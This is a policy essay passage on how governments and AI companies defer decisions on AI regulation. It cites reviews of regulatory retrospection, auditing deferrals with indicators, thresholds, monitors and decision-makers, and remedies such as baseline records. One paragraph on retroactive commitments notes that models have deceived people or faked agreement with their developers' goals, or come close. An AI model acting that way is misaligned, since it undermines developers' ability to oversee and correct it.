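Governments sometimes reconsider old decisions carefully, especially when a rule is already in force. *Reexamining Regulations* (2014), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined 22 federal agencies that President Obama had ordered to review their existing rules. The agencies planned more than 650 analyses between January 2011 and August 2013, and had finished and acted on 246 by then. More than 90 percent of those 246 led an agency to revise, clarify or remove regulatory text.

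The auditors did not check whether the changes achieved what the agencies expected. The agencies quantified the savings in only 38 cases, and their progress reports did not consistently cite the analysis and data behind a change. A later official would therefore struggle to reuse the work. Agencies most often cited a shortage of available staff and difficulty getting enough data as obstacles.

These reviews were also a small part of what the agencies did. In about 16 months, agencies completed 50 rule changes from the programme and finalised 4,739 new rules, according to Brookings' *Assessing regulatory retrospective review under the Obama administration*. Few outsiders took an interest, even when money was at stake. A proposal worth an estimated $87 million a year, to drop an outdated requirement for petrol pumps, drew 30 comments.

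Mastenbroek, van Voorst and Meuwese (2016), in *Closing the regulatory cycle?*, found that the European Commission evaluates laws mainly when legislation obliges it to. But GAO's *Reexamining Regulations* (2007) found that selected American agencies completed over 1,300 reviews between 2001 and 2006, more often by choice than because the law required it. American agencies often review a rule after complaints from the businesses that must follow it. No business has to follow a deferred restriction, so such complaints are missing and the European pattern is probably the better guide.

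### When starting again is right

There is a good argument for letting governments forget deferred decisions. If the Trump administration had been obliged to follow NTIA's plan, it would have had to carry out a policy that voters had rejected, with tools that no longer suited a field led by Chinese developers.

Keeping an old threshold can also preserve a mistake. An official who tracked the parameter counts in Biden's order until 2026 would have missed some dangerous models and worried about some harmless ones. Officials may also defend a threshold because they wrote it.

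Stark himself discusses the benefits of forgetting in *Institutional Amnesia in Government* and asks how much amnesia is enough. Dennis Grube, who studies institutional memory in several countries, suspects that "creative forgetting" can be useful because memories can constrain as well as enable. CSaP, the University of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, also reports that he admitted researchers don't yet know what happens when a government's memory changes.

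These are good reasons to reject an old threshold, but not to leave it unread. A new team can review the earlier indicators in an afternoon and record which ones it finds useless. Anchoring is the more serious worry, since people who see an old number tend to stay close to it. The team could avoid much of this by writing its own thresholds before reading the old ones. It would then need to explain any large differences, and sometimes the explanation will be that the old team was wrong.

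### Commitments that nobody made

Some people who want stricter AI policy propose retroactive if-then commitments for cases where no earlier commitment was recorded. They ask what a sensible person would have promised some years ago, and want companies to act as if they had made that promise. In one version, a sensible person in 2020 would have promised to pause AI development if a model seemed to deceive people or fake agreement with its developers' goals. Models have since done such things, or come close, so on this view developers should pause at least until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and the developers have put them in place.

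Imagining how people would have reacted a few years ago is a useful check on gradually falling standards. People get used to each new capability, and something that would have alarmed them in 2020 may be a footnote in a 2026 test report. Supporters of the idea also argue that it doesn't matter much whether a model has strictly met the old condition, because a pause is appropriate when a system looks potentially dangerous.

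The main weakness is hindsight. Suppose a thoughtful person in 2020 could have listed 20 warning signs, each with an independent 30 percent chance of appearing by 2026 whether or not AI was becoming dangerous. On average, six would have appeared. Someone who writes the list in 2026 will naturally remember those six and forget the other 14, so it will look as though every warning sign appeared. The chance that at least one of the 20 would appear is over 99.9 percent, so someone looking for a broken promise can nearly always find one.

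The imagined promise also has no agreed response. People in 2020 might have promised a pause, a study or a call to the government. They might equally have promised to relax if the harms they feared did not appear, which supporters of a pause have little reason to recall. The phrase "until safety researchers agree" does not name a decision-maker, and researchers may never agree.

The exercise is more convincing when it uses real documents. Anthropic's 2023 policy, NTIA's template and Karnofsky's tripwires are all dated, so anyone can compare them with later models. Where no such document exists, a panel could at least work only from material published before a chosen date, and list both the warning signs that appeared and those that didn't. Writing the commitments for 2028 now would be better still.

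### The audit

An outsider can check a deferral by asking the questions below in order. Each question depends on the ones before it. For example, a deferral without an indicator can't have a meaningful threshold.

| Part | What to ask | Document that would prove it | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | What will somebody measure, and what was its value on the day of the decision? | A test protocol with a first dated result | "Emerging risks", with no starting value |
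| Threshold | Which result would change the policy, and what happens if the result is unclear? | A signed annex with the value and the burden of proof | "Sufficiently dangerous" |
| Monitor | Who ran the test last, and when? | A dated list of finished tests, and a budget line | A named institute that has finished none |
| Decision-maker | Who must rule that the threshold has been reached? | A law or order that names one office | "The government will consider" |
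| Response | Could it begin without new drafting or a new law? | A finished draft rule and a legal opinion | A consultation on what to do |
| Date | On what day could an outsider say the promise was broken? | A published timetable | "In due course" |

To check whether a deferred decision is likely to restart, the auditor should also ask whether the next people to decide must refer to it, and look for the law, order or policy that requires them to.

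The auditor should ask for the document before anyone's opinion, because ratings of institutions depend heavily on who does the rating. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rated six AI governance arrangements on six qualities, such as accountability and resilience, and published the evidence for each of the 36 ratings. He or she acknowledges that another analyst could reasonably disagree on the borderline ratings, and calls for independent raters. Two people who audit the same deferral separately can at least find out whether they disagree about a document or only about how impressive it is.

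The table below applies the audit to the main cases. The EU column covers the Commission's conditional proposal of November 2025, and the California column covers the veto of SB 1047.

| Part | US open weights, 2024 | Anthropic before February 2026 | Anthropic since then | UK, February 2024 | EU proposal, 2025 | California, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Several suggested, including the runway | Capability tests | Capability tests | Five tests, mostly matters of judgement | Whether standards and guidance were ready | None |
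| Threshold | None | Written, but ambiguous | Written, and much higher for AI research | None | "Adequate", undefined | None |
| Monitor | Testing centre, with nobody in charge of the whole list | Its own testers | Its own testers, with outside review in some cases | AI Safety Institute | Commission | Expert group |
| Decision-maker | None | Company leadership | Company leadership | Ministers, none by name | Commission | Legislature and governor |
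| Response | "Consider" intervening | Safeguards or a pause, with an escape clause | Some safeguards; no promise to pause | Consider a law | Duties begin automatically | None |
| Date | None | Tied to the next training run or release | Reports every three to six months | Policy update by the end of 2024 | December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest | None |
| Use of the old work on reopening | None found | Yes, in version 3.0 | Yes, in three smaller revisions | None found | Yes, lawmakers kept the final dates | Yes for disclosure, no for the ban on risky releases |

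Anthropic's old policy and the Commission's proposal do best on the six parts, yet Anthropic gave up its pause commitment and EU lawmakers deleted the Commission's condition. Commitments that score well can still be changed, but outsiders can see exactly what has changed, which they couldn't do with the American or British deferral. California does badly on nearly every row and still reused its work, because a determined senator made up for what the veto had left out, but few governments can count on having such a legislator.

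### Remedies and their costs

A baseline record is the cheapest remedy. It would contain the indicator's value on the day of the decision, the test, the full results, the reasons for deferring and any dissent. Officials should also keep a copy of a strong open-weight model and its scores, because they can rerun it years later, when a company may have withdrawn its closed models. The computing for some tests is cheap. At the earlier prices, ten runs of the simulated network attack would cost about $12 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Most of the expense is staff time and secure storage for test questions that could help an attacker.

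A named owner costs more, because somebody has to pay for the post for years in which nothing may happen. Stark's findings suggest putting the post in an expert agency. Three senior officials reportedly moved in the opposite direction, from the US testing centre to the White House, the kind of office where institutional memory tends to be shortest. But an owner in a distant agency may remember everything and have no influence. Owners may also exaggerate a danger to protect their jobs. After its 2009 bushfires, the Australian state of Victoria appointed an independent monitor to check that officials carried out the inquiry's recommendations, and ANZSOG cites this as an example of oversight that worked. A similar monitor could watch both the owner and the ministers.

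The most direct way to address restarts is to require officials to explain departures from the earlier decision. Anyone who reopens the question would have to list the old indicators and thresholds, give their current values and justify each one they drop. American agencies already have a similar duty when they change a policy. In FCC v. Fox (2009), the Supreme Court required them to acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, with a fuller explanation if they now contradict their earlier findings of fact. That duty covers formal agency action, so it would not apply to a White House framework or an advisory report, but Congress could extend it to both. The explanation might take a few days to write. The larger problems are lawsuits over whether it was good enough and the risk that officials will paste in the same paragraph every time.

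The last remedy is a default that applies when nobody makes a decision. In its strong form, a restriction begins automatically, which carries all the risks of a poorly chosen trigger. A milder default would keep the old indicators and thresholds in force until a new decision replaces them, and require the monitor to publish the current values every six months. This restricts nobody, so it should attract less opposition, and a new government could still end it by signing a page of reasons. However, an outdated threshold would keep producing alarms that officials have to answer, and after enough false ones they may stop reading the reports.
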